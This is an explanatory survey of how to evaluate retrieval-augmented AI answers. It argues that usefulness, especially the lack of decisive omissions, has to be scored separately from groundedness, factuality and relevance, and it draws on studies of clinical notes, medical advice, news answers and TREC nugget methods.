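# Scoring the usefulness of generated answers separately from factuality and relevance

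## What groundedness, factuality, relevance and usefulness each measure

Usefulness measures how well an AI-generated answer gives the asker what they need to understand a matter or act well. Researchers and developers more often score whether source documents support the answer (groundedness), whether it is true (factuality) and whether it addresses the question (relevance). An answer can do well on all three and still lack the fact the asker most needed, which is the reason to score usefulness separately.

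Much of this scoring concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, describes in two steps. In retrieval, software selects a handful of documents from a large collection by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In generation, the system passes those documents and the question to a large language model, which uses both to write its answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for adding retrieval. A model on its own cannot answer questions about events after its training, and it struggles to memorise facts that its training text rarely mentions. A single shop's returns policy is an example of such a fact.

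### One question about a laptop

Suppose a shop runs such a system over its help pages, and its returns policy contains five facts. Three of them are vital, meaning that a good answer about returns must contain them:

- Customers can return a laptop within 30 days.
- The shop refunds 70% of the price of an opened laptop.
- The customer must show proof of purchase.

The other two are merely okay, meaning that they help but an answer can do without them: any branch accepts returns, and refunds take five working days. (Evaluators call short pieces of information like these nuggets.)

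A customer asks, "Can I return a laptop?" The system gives Answer A, which says that customers can return laptops within 30 days at any branch. It leaves out the rule that opened laptops are refunded at 70%. A customer who paid £1,000 and has opened the box will now expect £1,000 back but get £700. Another, who is deciding whether to try the laptop at home, might have kept the box sealed if the answer had mentioned the deduction. The missing rule is a decisive omission, which is a missing fact that would change what a reasonable asker believes or does.

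An evaluator can ask four questions about Answer A.

| Score | Question | Point of comparison | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Do the source documents support the claims? | The retrieved documents | Yes, 2 claims of 2 |
| Factuality | Are the claims true of the world? | The facts, whatever the documents contain | Yes, both |
| Relevance | Does the answer address the question? | The question | Yes |
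| Usefulness | Does the asker get what they need to understand or act well? | The asker's need | Not if the box is open |

Names vary from one author to the next. "Faithfulness" and "support" usually mean groundedness, and "utility" and "helpfulness" usually mean usefulness.

### Groundedness

Es and colleagues compute groundedness in two passes. A language model breaks the answer into short statements, then reads those statements beside the retrieved text and decides, yes or no, whether each one follows from it. The score is a ratio:

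groundedness = claims that the source documents support ÷ all claims in the answer

Answer A scores 2/2, or 1. An answer that added the 70% rule would score 3/3, also 1. The denominator counts only the claims an answer makes, so leaving out a fact cannot lower the score. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the documentation for a set of scoring tools, describes groundedness as precision (nothing in the answer goes beyond the sources) and completeness as recall (nothing critical is missing).

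*RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) sets out the same ratio. The organisers of a 2025 competition for RAG systems likewise checked whether at least one retrieved passage entailed each claim, according to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025). Other versions of the measure can give very different numbers for the same answer, so a published groundedness figure means little without the rule used to calculate it.

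*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports on an evaluation exercise backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors grade each sentence of an answer against the first document it cites: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In the overview's worked example, an answer has three sentences, one partly supported by its citation, one fully supported and one with no citation, for a total of 1.5 points. Dividing by the two citations gives a "weighted precision" of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a "weighted recall" of 0.5. The name "weighted recall" can mislead, because the measure is based on the sentences in the answer, not the facts that the answer ought to contain. It therefore does not detect omissions either.

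Google's researchers are stricter. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, fail the whole answer if it contains a single unsupported claim.

A much looser rule counts an answer as grounded if it contradicts nothing in the documents. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a software package with this rule and reported scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for its systems. Without any documents, the score rose to 0.978 because the answers had nothing to contradict, and the paper calls this figure a measurement artefact. The same answers would have scored about zero under the ratio of supported claims.

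### Factuality

Factuality has a similar formula, true claims divided by all claims, though evaluators often give one verdict on the whole answer instead. Cheng and colleagues test it with 2,104 short questions that a model must answer from memory. Each has a single answer that Wikipedia confirms, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another system's output) compares the reply with it. Models that do better on this test are not always better at staying within a document. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro on groundedness (74.2% to 69.0%) but lower on world knowledge (63.2% to 76.4%).

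Magesh and colleagues mark a legal answer as incorrect if any part of it is false. An answer that gives correct information without fully addressing the question still counts as correct, and they call it "accurate" if its citations also hold up. Answer A would pass despite omitting the 70% rule, because their label "incomplete" covers only refusals and answers without citations. These choices are sensible for a study of hallucination, which is concerned with false statements and false sourcing. But they found one product accurate on 65% of queries, and some of those answers may have left out something the lawyer needed.

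### Relevance

To score relevance, Es and colleagues have a language model work backwards. Given only the answer, it writes several questions that the answer could be a reply to. Software then turns each of these, and the original question, into embeddings and measures how close they lie (their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction):

relevance = average similarity between the original question and the regenerated ones

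A model might regenerate the question "Where, and by when, can I return a laptop?" from Answer A. This is close to what the customer asked, so the score would be high.

Es and colleagues intend this score to ignore factuality and penalise incomplete answers, but it is not clear that it can do the second very well. The calculation compares questions with questions, so a missing fact lowers the score only if its absence makes the answer look like a reply to a different question. They tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write some deliberately incomplete answers. The score agreed with human annotators on which answer was more relevant in 78% of pairs, compared with 95% for groundedness. They attribute the gap largely to the often subtle differences between the answers, and an omission like the one in Answer A is also subtle.

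Relevance scores can also overrate generic answers that share the question's vocabulary, as Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) warn in *SCORE*, a study of answers about natural hazards. They replace subject terms such as "wildfire" or "electrical grid" with placeholders before the model regenerates the question, so that repeating those terms doesn't raise an answer's score.

The other common method is to ask an LLM judge for a rating. Microsoft's relevance tool gives a single whole-number score from 1 to 5 for an answer's "accuracy, completeness, and direct relevance", with 3 as the default pass mark. An answer could score 2 because it is false, incomplete or about the wrong subject, and a developer cannot tell from the score which problem to fix. The term "relevance" is more useful if it covers only whether the answer addresses the question.

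### Usefulness

Researchers were dissatisfied with relevance as a measure long before language models existed. Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the near-ideal way to judge a document search system would be to use its users' own estimates of what its output was worth to them, if anyone could quantify those estimates properly. Cooper conceded that this was impractical and outlined compromises. Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, replied that the target should be whether users perform their tasks better, not whether they are satisfied. The laptop customer's case supports Soergel's view. They may well leave the chat satisfied with Answer A and learn of the deduction only at the counter. Perceived usefulness, or how useful a reader says an answer is, would then be high even though the answer had helped them poorly.

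Soergel also held that recall, the share of the relevant material that a search finds, is unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others. Something similar is true of facts within an answer. A customer may lose £300 if the answer leaves out the 70% rule, but will only wait a little longer than they hoped if it leaves out the five working days.

Since both user estimates and task performance are laborious to collect, evaluators mostly measure one part of usefulness, completeness:

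completeness = listed facts that the answer contains ÷ all facts on the list

Answer A scores 1/3 on the vital facts. The score can reflect omissions because the list of facts comes from outside the answer. Cheng and colleagues use such lists for questions about images, judging separately whether an answer covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything known. Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage more often than GPT-5 (68.4% to 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% to 57.3%).

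A score designed to check critical details can still miss their absence if it has no outside list of the details an answer should include. Shomee and colleagues check whether an answer's claims correctly specify the type of hazard, the place, the period and the intensity. But if no claim mentions a period, their formula leaves the period out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the omission doesn't lower the answer's score.

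Completeness is only one part of usefulness. An answer could contain all five facts about returns but put the refund rule where few customers would read it. Customers also have different needs, and someone with a sealed box and a receipt loses nothing by getting Answer A. The evaluator cannot tell from the question which kind of customer is asking, so they have to decide what a reasonable asker might need.

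### Cases where the scores come apart

An answer can be grounded in the wrong document. If the shop leaves an old policy with a 60-day limit among its help pages and the system retrieves it, the answer "within 60 days" is fully grounded but false. Magesh and colleagues found a similar error in LexisNexis's legal research tool, which gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a precedent the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a real case that describes *Casey* and is still good law. For this reason, the researchers count an answer as grounded only if its source is the law that governs the question, a stricter requirement than the ratio above.

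An answer can also be true but unsupported. If the system retrieves only part of the returns policy and the model correctly adds from elsewhere that refunds take five working days, groundedness still falls to 2/3. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports on 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. The exact size of that gap is open to doubt because Oumi sells tools for building models of the kind it used as the judge, it could not see exactly what text Google's model had received, and Google objected that the test questions were unrepresentative and contained errors. The correctness figure also covers only the answer to the question, not the rest of the summary.

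Finally, an answer can be on topic and nearly empty. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this reply. They warn that a system can get a high groundedness score with short, evasive replies like this, so they have LLM judges disqualify any answer that does not sufficiently address the request. That check should catch a reply such as "Our returns policy covers laptops," but it could well miss Answer A, which gives a definite number of days.

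### Useful documents and useful answers

In research on search engines, "usefulness" often describes a retrieved document rather than the answer a model writes from it. *UsefulBench* (Schimanski, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) explains the term with the question of whether Paris is larger than Berlin. A text about Paris being in France is relevant to the question by the usual test of similar wording and meaning, but it doesn't help answer it. Three professional analysts searched 15 corporate sustainability reports and labelled 1,061 passages for relevance and usefulness. Of the 652 passages they judged highly relevant, 243 were only partly useful and 9 were not useful at all. They found no useful passage that was irrelevant.

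Dewan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, automate usefulness labels with a method named TRUE (Task-aware Rubric-based Usefulness Evaluation). The method starts with records of real search sessions, including what people clicked, how long they stayed on a page and how satisfied they were. A reasoning model looks for patterns that link this behaviour to usefulness and, over several rounds, turns them into a rubric, a written set of grading rules. Another model then uses the rubric to label each clicked document from 0 (not useful at all) to 3 (very useful). On a dataset of long search sessions, the best model's labels had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human labels, up from 0.38 with a step-by-step prompt and no rubric. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order, and 0 means none. The method was weakest on documents whose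 relevance did not predict their usefulness. For documents of low relevance that people had found highly useful, the correlation was about zero (−0.02).

Even perfect document labels would not score the answer. The shop's policy page contains all five facts and deserves the top label, but that label doesn't show how many of the facts Answer A, which came from that page, gives the customer. Document usefulness does limit the answer, since the model can hardly report a refund rule that retrieval never found. In Upadhyay and colleagues' method, assessors grade each document by how many parts of the question it covers, and the answer gets separate scores for completeness and support.

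An evaluator who wants to score usefulness therefore starts by identifying how true, well-sourced answers fail, then lists the facts a good answer to each question must contain and scores answers against that list. Direct ratings of usefulness can catch what the list misses, and an LLM judge can do some of the work of finding omissions. The evaluator then has to check that the new score adds information beyond the groundedness, factuality and relevance scores, and decide how, if at all, to combine the four. The last step is to test whether people who read higher-scoring answers act better as a result.

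## How a true and well-sourced answer can still fail, and how often this happens

Answer A misleads the customer who has opened the box, although both of its claims are true, because people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out as well as from what the speaker says. The philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations behind these conclusions as maxims that people in a conversation normally follow. His maxim of quality is to say only what one believes to be true and has adequate evidence for. His maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. A customer who assumes the shop is following the maxim of quantity will reason that if opening the box affected the refund, the answer would have mentioned it.

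Factuality and groundedness roughly match the two parts of the maxim of quality, which are truth and evidence. Neither measures quantity, so an answer can get full marks on both and still break the maxim of quantity, which the customer was relying on.

### How people fill in what an answer leaves out

Joshi, Webber and Weischedel (1984), in *Preventing False Inferences*, worked out this reasoning step by step for computer systems that answer questions. They started from the logician Raymond Reiter's idea of a default rule, a rule for drawing a conclusion unless there is a reason not to. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly. In conversation, listeners have an extra reason to draw such conclusions, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned anything unusual.

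Their example is a question about whether Sam is an associate professor. Most associate professors have tenure, but Sam doesn't. If the reply is simply "Yes", the questioner can reason as follows:

1. The respondent has said that Sam is an associate professor.
2. Most associate professors have tenure.
3. The respondent has not said that Sam lacks tenure.
4. Nothing else the questioner knows rules it out.
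5. Therefore, Sam has tenure.

The conclusion is false even though every premise is true. The laptop customer reasons the same way from "you can return it within 30 days" to an expected refund of £1,000, since most shops that accept a return refund the full price and this one hasn't said otherwise.

Joshi had already proposed a stricter version of the maxim of quality, and the 1984 paper applies it to answering questions. Under this version, if what speakers plan to say may imply something false, they must add enough information to block that conclusion. The reply about Sam becomes "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." The shop's reply becomes "Yes, within 30 days, but we refund only 70% of the price if you have opened it."

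People expect even more from an expert. A student who asks near the end of term, "Can I drop this course?" probably wants to avoid a bad grade, and expects an adviser to respond to that goal as well as to the literal question. Joshi and colleagues set out what the adviser should say in four situations:

| Situation | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| Dropping the course would solve the problem, and nothing else would | Yes, and it's the only thing that will work |
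| Dropping it would work, but something else would work better | Yes, but there is a better option |
| Dropping it wouldn't work, but something else would | No, but there is another option |
| Nothing would work | No, and nothing else will work either |

A bare "yes" or "no" misleads the student whenever there is a better option than the one they asked about. If it is too late to drop the course but the student could still ask for more time to finish the work, "No" is true, but the student may lose the grade because the answer didn't mention the extension.

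A rule like this could demand far too much, since nobody can foresee every conclusion that a listener might draw. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit it. To work out a direct answer, a respondent brings part of what they know into focus, and they have to block only the false conclusions that they can check against that part. (The paper leaves open exactly what counts as being in focus.)

For a RAG system, the rough equivalent is the documents it retrieved. The system that wrote Answer A had the whole returns policy, including the 70% rule, so it falls short even under the limited version. If the 70% rule had instead been on a separate refunds page that the system never retrieved, the model that wrote the answer would have met the limited version, but the customer would still have lost £300. The limit can help a developer decide whether to repair the retrieval step or the writing step. It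 shouldn't affect a usefulness score, because the customer is no better off when the fault lies in retrieval.

### Paltering

People sometimes exploit these inferences deliberately. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014), in *Artful Paltering*, study paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression". In one of their examples, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but it expects no growth next year. A negotiator who wants the other side to expect more growth can truthfully mention only the ten years of growth. Another example is President Clinton's statement in January 1998 that there "is" no sexual relationship with an intern, when the relationship had ended months before.

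Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from a lie of commission, in which the speaker says something false, and from a lie of omission, in which the speaker fails to correct a mistaken belief. In paltering, a true statement helps to create the mistaken belief. Answer A has this form, because its statement about the 30 days leads the customer to expect their money back. It may not count as paltering, though, because paltering requires an intention to mislead, and a language model may have left out the 70% rule without one. An evaluator of usefulness can leave that question open, because the customer loses £300 either way.

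People who palter judge it very differently from the people they mislead. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 65 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 66% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 80% considered their own paltering honest. But in a later experiment, people on the receiving end judged it to be as unethical as an outright lie, while outside observers were more lenient. Annotators who grade answers are also outside observers, with nothing at stake in the refund, so they may well be more forgiving of Answer A than a customer at the counter. The experiment only suggests this, because it concerned ethics rather than usefulness.

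Asking better questions would protect some people, if they knew what to ask. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Schweitzer and Croson in which participants negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask directly about problems never heard about the fault. A customer who doesn't know that opening the box matters is in a similar position, because they won't think to ask.

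### Kinds of decisive omission

Decisive omissions differ in what is missing, and the differences affect where an evaluator has to look for the missing fact. Six kinds cover most of the examples in this literature:

- A condition or exception. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, a new user of a mail program has read all their messages and asks how to leave it. They can just press the return key, but this works only when they have read everything. If the answer doesn't mention the condition, they will be stuck the next time they want to leave early.
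- Contrary evidence. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues, participants imagine selling a used car that started without trouble last week at −5°F but twice in the past year needed a mechanic to start at all. A seller who mentions only the cold morning has said nothing false.
- Size or base rate. Suppose the shop's system tells a customer that an extended warranty halves their chance of paying for a repair. The customer might decline the warranty if they knew that the chance falls from 2% to 1%.
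- A date. An answer gives the death toll of an earthquake but not the day of the count, while rescuers are still searching the rubble.
- A necessary next step. The student learns that it is too late to drop the course, but not that they must ask for extra time before term ends.
- An uncorrected false assumption. Someone asks how many French students failed a difficult course. If the university has no French students, the answer "None" is true, but the questioner will probably conclude that French students did well.

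When an answer leaves out a condition, that condition is often on the same page as the fact the answer gives, as the 70% rule is. Contrary evidence may be in a different document, and a system that retrieves only passages resembling the question could easily miss it. A false assumption is in the question itself. An evaluator who compares answers only with the retrieved documents will therefore be better at finding missing conditions than contrary evidence or false assumptions.

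The kinds can also overlap. An answer that fails to mention that a returns policy changes next week omits both a condition and a date, and which label an evaluator picks matters little as long as they notice the omission.

### Is this only factuality at the level of what an answer implies?

A sceptic might say that usefulness adds nothing here, because a thorough fact-checker could list Answer A's false implication, that the customer will get a full refund, among its claims and mark it wrong. The literature gives this view some support. Joshi's rule revises the maxim of quality, which concerns truth, and people who had been targets of paltering condemned it as strongly as lying.

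But the fact-checker would need a way to decide which implications to list. Answer A implies that the customer will get a full refund, which is true if the box is sealed but false if the customer has opened it. The fact-checker can't tell these cases apart from the answer's wording. To find the false implication, the fact-checker must already know the 70% rule and notice that the answer doesn't mention it, which is the same work as comparing the answer with a list of facts it should contain.

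Other omissions create no false impression. Suppose the system had replied, "You can return a laptop within 30 days. The refund depends on its condition, so please ask in a branch." Everything this reply says or implies is true, and the customer can tell that something is missing, but they still can't decide whether to open the box this evening. Even a perfect measure of implied factuality would rate this reply as highly as one that gave the 70% figure.

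The two scores can overlap, as the sceptic says. If an evaluator includes implied claims under factuality, the missing 70% rule will lower both scores, and anyone who adds them will count one error twice. It is simpler to limit factuality to what an answer states and record omissions under usefulness.

### If every answer omits something, which omissions count?

Answer A also leaves out the shop's opening hours, the history of its returns policy and countless other facts. If every omission counted against an answer, the best answer would have to be endless. The evaluator can instead count only decisive omissions, which are missing facts that would change what a reasonable asker does or believes.

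The test gives sensible results for the returns policy. The 70% rule passes, and so does the proof-of-purchase requirement, because someone who learned of it would look for the receipt before setting out. The detail about five working days fails, because few people would change their plans over it.

It is hard to decide who the reasonable asker is, because customers' needs differ. Estimating how many askers a fact affects and how much it is worth to them makes this less vague. Suppose that 1 in 10 people who ask about returns are about to open the box and would keep it sealed if they knew about a £300 deduction. Mentioning the rule is then worth an average of £30 per asker and adds a few seconds of reading. Mentioning the five working days might be worth a few pence. These numbers are invented, and a shop would have to guess the real ones, but even a rough guess would be enough to tell which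 fact is more useful.

The same test also limits how far an answer must go in pursuing the asker's goals. Joshi and colleagues leave a harder case for future work, in which someone asks whether they can buy a $50,000 savings bond. They can, but other investments would give the same security with higher returns. A reasonable asker would want to know that, so a financial adviser who answered only "yes" would have left out something decisive. The same standard may not suit a bank's help page, which has a narrower purpose. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the system is for before applying the test.

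### How often grounded text leaves out something decisive

The most direct evidence comes from research that checked the same texts for both unsupported statements and omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this for clinical notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, producing 450 notes. Two of the 50 doctors they recruited reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

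The doctors labelled a sentence in the note a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and they labelled a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript an omission if the note left it out. They called either error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which is close to the test for a decisive omission.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
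|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in the notes | 3.45% of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note, on average | 0.19 | 0.64 |

By this count, about 98.5% of the sentences in the notes were supported, which most evaluators would consider an excellent groundedness score. Yet there were nearly two major omissions for every three notes.

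Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger proportion of them are major. This is true of any single error, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The hallucination rate (1.47%) and the omission rate (3.45%) also aren't directly comparable. The omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, much of which presumably didn't belong in a clinical note, so the share of relevant facts omitted must have been higher than 3.45%, possibly much higher.

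One series of prompts in this research reduced omissions much more than hallucinations. The researchers wanted notes in a fixed format that an electronic record system could read. With their first prompt, 25 notes contained 4 hallucinations and 61 major omissions. They revised the prompt several times, adding instructions about headings and a list of writing rules, such as recording every important symptom that the patient did not have. The final version produced 3 hallucinations and no major omissions. A developer who tracked only hallucinations would have seen almost no improvement, even though the first prompt left out more than two important facts per note on average.

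Hallucinations and omissions sometimes increase together. When the researchers had the model break the transcript into short facts before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 with a more direct prompt. A groundedness score would have shown that this change made the notes worse.

The exact rates may not generalise, because Asgari and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, used the same 25 consultations throughout, and began from the prompts in their own product. A clinical note is also a summary rather than an answer to a question. People leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work by Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions in notes written by people.

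### Omissions in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) is a much larger evaluation and covers answers to questions. It tested 20 language models and 4 RAG tools for clinicians on requests for specialist advice. The 100 cases are based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The cases cover 10 specialties, and each also has 10 variants that change details of the patient's situation but not the right advice.

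The researchers listed the things a doctor might do in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated every option from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that the doctor should do it and 3 or less means that the doctor should not. For a simple urinary tract infection, the appropriate actions might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Opioids for the pain would be inappropriate. Failing to recommend an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission, 8 is moderate and 7 is mild. Recommending an action rated 1 is a severe error of commission, 2 is moderate and 3 is mild. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave it that rating.

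The ratings suggest that experts can often agree about what an answer needs to contain, at least in medicine. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. An LLM judge then compared each answer with the list, and agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

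Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing would create the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can only produce omissions, so in the other 63% of cases no omission could have counted as severe. Compared with that 37%, a rate of 24.6% is more worrying than it first appears, although every system did better than doing nothing.

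The four RAG tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. This result bears most directly on grounded answers, and it favours retrieval. However, the 80% figure is for all the systems together and may be too high for the RAG tools, because omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker systems (the correlation with overall performance was −0.77). Wu and colleagues didn't evaluate the tools' citations, so their results can't show whether the remaining omissions occurred in well-sourced answers or in answers that also had other problems.

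The benchmark does show that correct advice often came with gaps. Wu and colleagues calculate two quantities for each system:

precision = weight of the appropriate recommendations ÷ weight of all the recommendations that match the list

recall = weight of the appropriate actions that the answer covers ÷ weight of all appropriate actions on the list

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and a partly covered item, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, gets half credit. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision, meaning it was better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the important ones.

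The main score is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, one with a severity weight of 24, one with 8 and two with 1, for a total of 34. Two answers give only appropriate advice, so both have a precision of 1. The first leaves out the most important action, so its recall is 10/34, or 0.29, and its F1 is 0.45. The second includes the two heaviest actions but leaves out both minor ones, so its recall is 32/34, or 0.94, and its F1 is 0.97. If every action counted equally, the first answer would have the higher recall (3/4 against 2/4) despite its dangerous omission. Severity weights bring the score much closer to what a patient would care about.

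The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of systems remained stable under small changes to them. That is a reasonable technical criterion, but it doesn't mean that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. F1 also combines bad advice with missing advice, so precision and recall are worth reporting beside it.

The omission figures may be too high. The LLM judge often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions, of all severities, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist answering a narrow question might not consider part of the job, although the instructions in some of the tests explicitly asked for them. Excluding whole categories of action left the ranking of the systems broadly unchanged, so the comparisons are more dependable than the absolute rates. Wu and colleagues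 stress that they measured the potential for harm on a selected set of cases, not harm to patients.

Even with these qualifications, the main worry remains that a trusted but incomplete answer, as Wu and colleagues put it, "looks identical to one that is comprehensive." A doctor can read a bad recommendation and object to it, but to notice that a good plan is missing a test, the doctor has to think of that test unprompted. The doctor may have consulted the system because they were unsure which tests to order.

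Asking for completeness does not reliably help. Wu and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words. These improved the general-purpose models but made the RAG tools worse, perhaps because their makers had already tuned their own hidden instructions. Every system also performed worse when the researchers changed details that should not have mattered, though the RAG tools declined less. A single test question is therefore weak evidence that a system will mention the important fact the next time someone asks.

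A model's omissions can also be much more harmful on some topics than on others. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in clinical answers, scores six models on a scale from 0 (no omission harm) to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one harm-reduction scenario, where the other five models scored 1 or 2. Many of these scores come from a single response, so any one of them could be a fluke. But a model's average score could easily hide a topic on which the model regularly leaves out what matters most.

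### Missing context in answers about the news

Medicine may be unusual in how many things a good answer has to include. For news, the best evidence comes from a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on several criteria. The criterion closest to completeness is context, meaning whether an answer gives a non-expert enough information, or enough of the relevant perspectives, to form a complete and accurate picture.

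| Criterion | Answers with significant issues |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Any criterion | 45% |

About one answer in seven seriously lacked context. Unlike in the medical studies, other problems were more common, although Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%.

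The journalists rated both sourcing and context in each answer. They judged sourcing by whether the cited source supports the claims, which is a form of groundedness. But the percentages are given separately for each criterion, so we can't tell from them how many answers lacked context but were otherwise sound. That number could be anywhere from none to 14% of the total. At least some of the failures occurred together, and one answer could have been rejected on any of the scores. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact, linked to an unrelated video and, in the evaluator's words, gave "zero context, nothing".

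Answers about complicated or fast-changing subjects had the most problems. 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Part of the gap may be due to wrong figures and part to missing context, since a death toll needs a date and the number of host countries doesn't.

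The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the prompts asked the assistants to rely on their material where possible. The assistants have also changed since mid-2025. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between its first round of research and this one.

The lower rate of omissions in news may partly reflect how the evaluators looked for them. Wu and colleagues compared each answer with a list of specific actions, and Asgari and colleagues had doctors go through the transcript sentence by sentence, while the journalists answered a general question about whether the context was sufficient. Even someone who knows the subject well can easily overlook a missing fact when answering such a general question, because nothing in the text indicates that it is missing.

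## Listing what a useful answer must contain

An evaluator can check a doubtful claim against the sources, but an omission "leaves no text to point at" (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). In their study of AI-written clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, language models detected added or altered content far more often than missing content. To find omissions, the evaluator therefore needs a standard from outside the answer, usually a list of the facts it should contain.

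Counting the facts in an answer doesn't measure its usefulness unless the necessary facts are listed first. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry et al., 2025) describes an earlier shortcut that divides the number of verified facts in an answer by a fixed target and caps the result at 1. Answer A scores 1 with a target of two facts and 2/3 with a target of three. Adding the shop's opening hours would raise the second score to 1, but the customer with the open box would still lose £300.

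Dejl and colleagues accept that it is practically impossible to draw up a definitive set of facts for an answer, so whoever makes the list has to decide where the facts come from and which of them matter.

### From documents to nuggets

Evaluators have used nuggets, short statements of the most important information about a topic, since the 2003 question answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), according to *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Assessors have traditionally written them by hand after getting to know a topic and reading documents about it. This takes so long that it is hard to do for many questions.

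AutoNuggetizer, which the organisers of TREC's RAG track introduced in 2024, gives most of this work to language models. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how they used it in 2025, when the questions were two or three sentences long. In one of them, someone wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset are changing it. The procedure has seven steps:

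1. Split the question. One model drafts up to ten parts, such as "athlete compensation issues", a stronger model refines them, and people correct the result.
2. Select the documents. Every document with a relevance grade of at least 1 out of 4 goes in. A grade of 1 means only that the document has some general information on the subject, so the bar is low.
3. Propose nuggets. Four language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each write their own.
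4. Merge them. GPT-4.1 combines the four sets and removes duplicates.
5. Label each nugget vital or okay.
6. Map each nugget to a part of the question, adding a new part if none fits.
7. Edit. Human assessors rewrite unclear nuggets, split those that contain several facts and correct the labels. In this version of the procedure they also do the mapping.

For the question about sport, one vital nugget is that athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial. An okay nugget is that the major leagues earn most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise. Another vital nugget, that business interests shape athletes' pay, media rights and management, combines three facts. An answer could contain one without the others, which is why the editors need to split such nuggets. The mapping is also useful because it shows which parts of the question have no nuggets.

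The list can contain only what the selected documents contain. If the 70% rule is on a page that nobody selected, no answer loses marks for leaving it out. The choice of documents mattered at TREC, where automatic scores followed the fully manual ones more closely when people, rather than models, had judged which documents were relevant.

### Choosing which nuggets to keep

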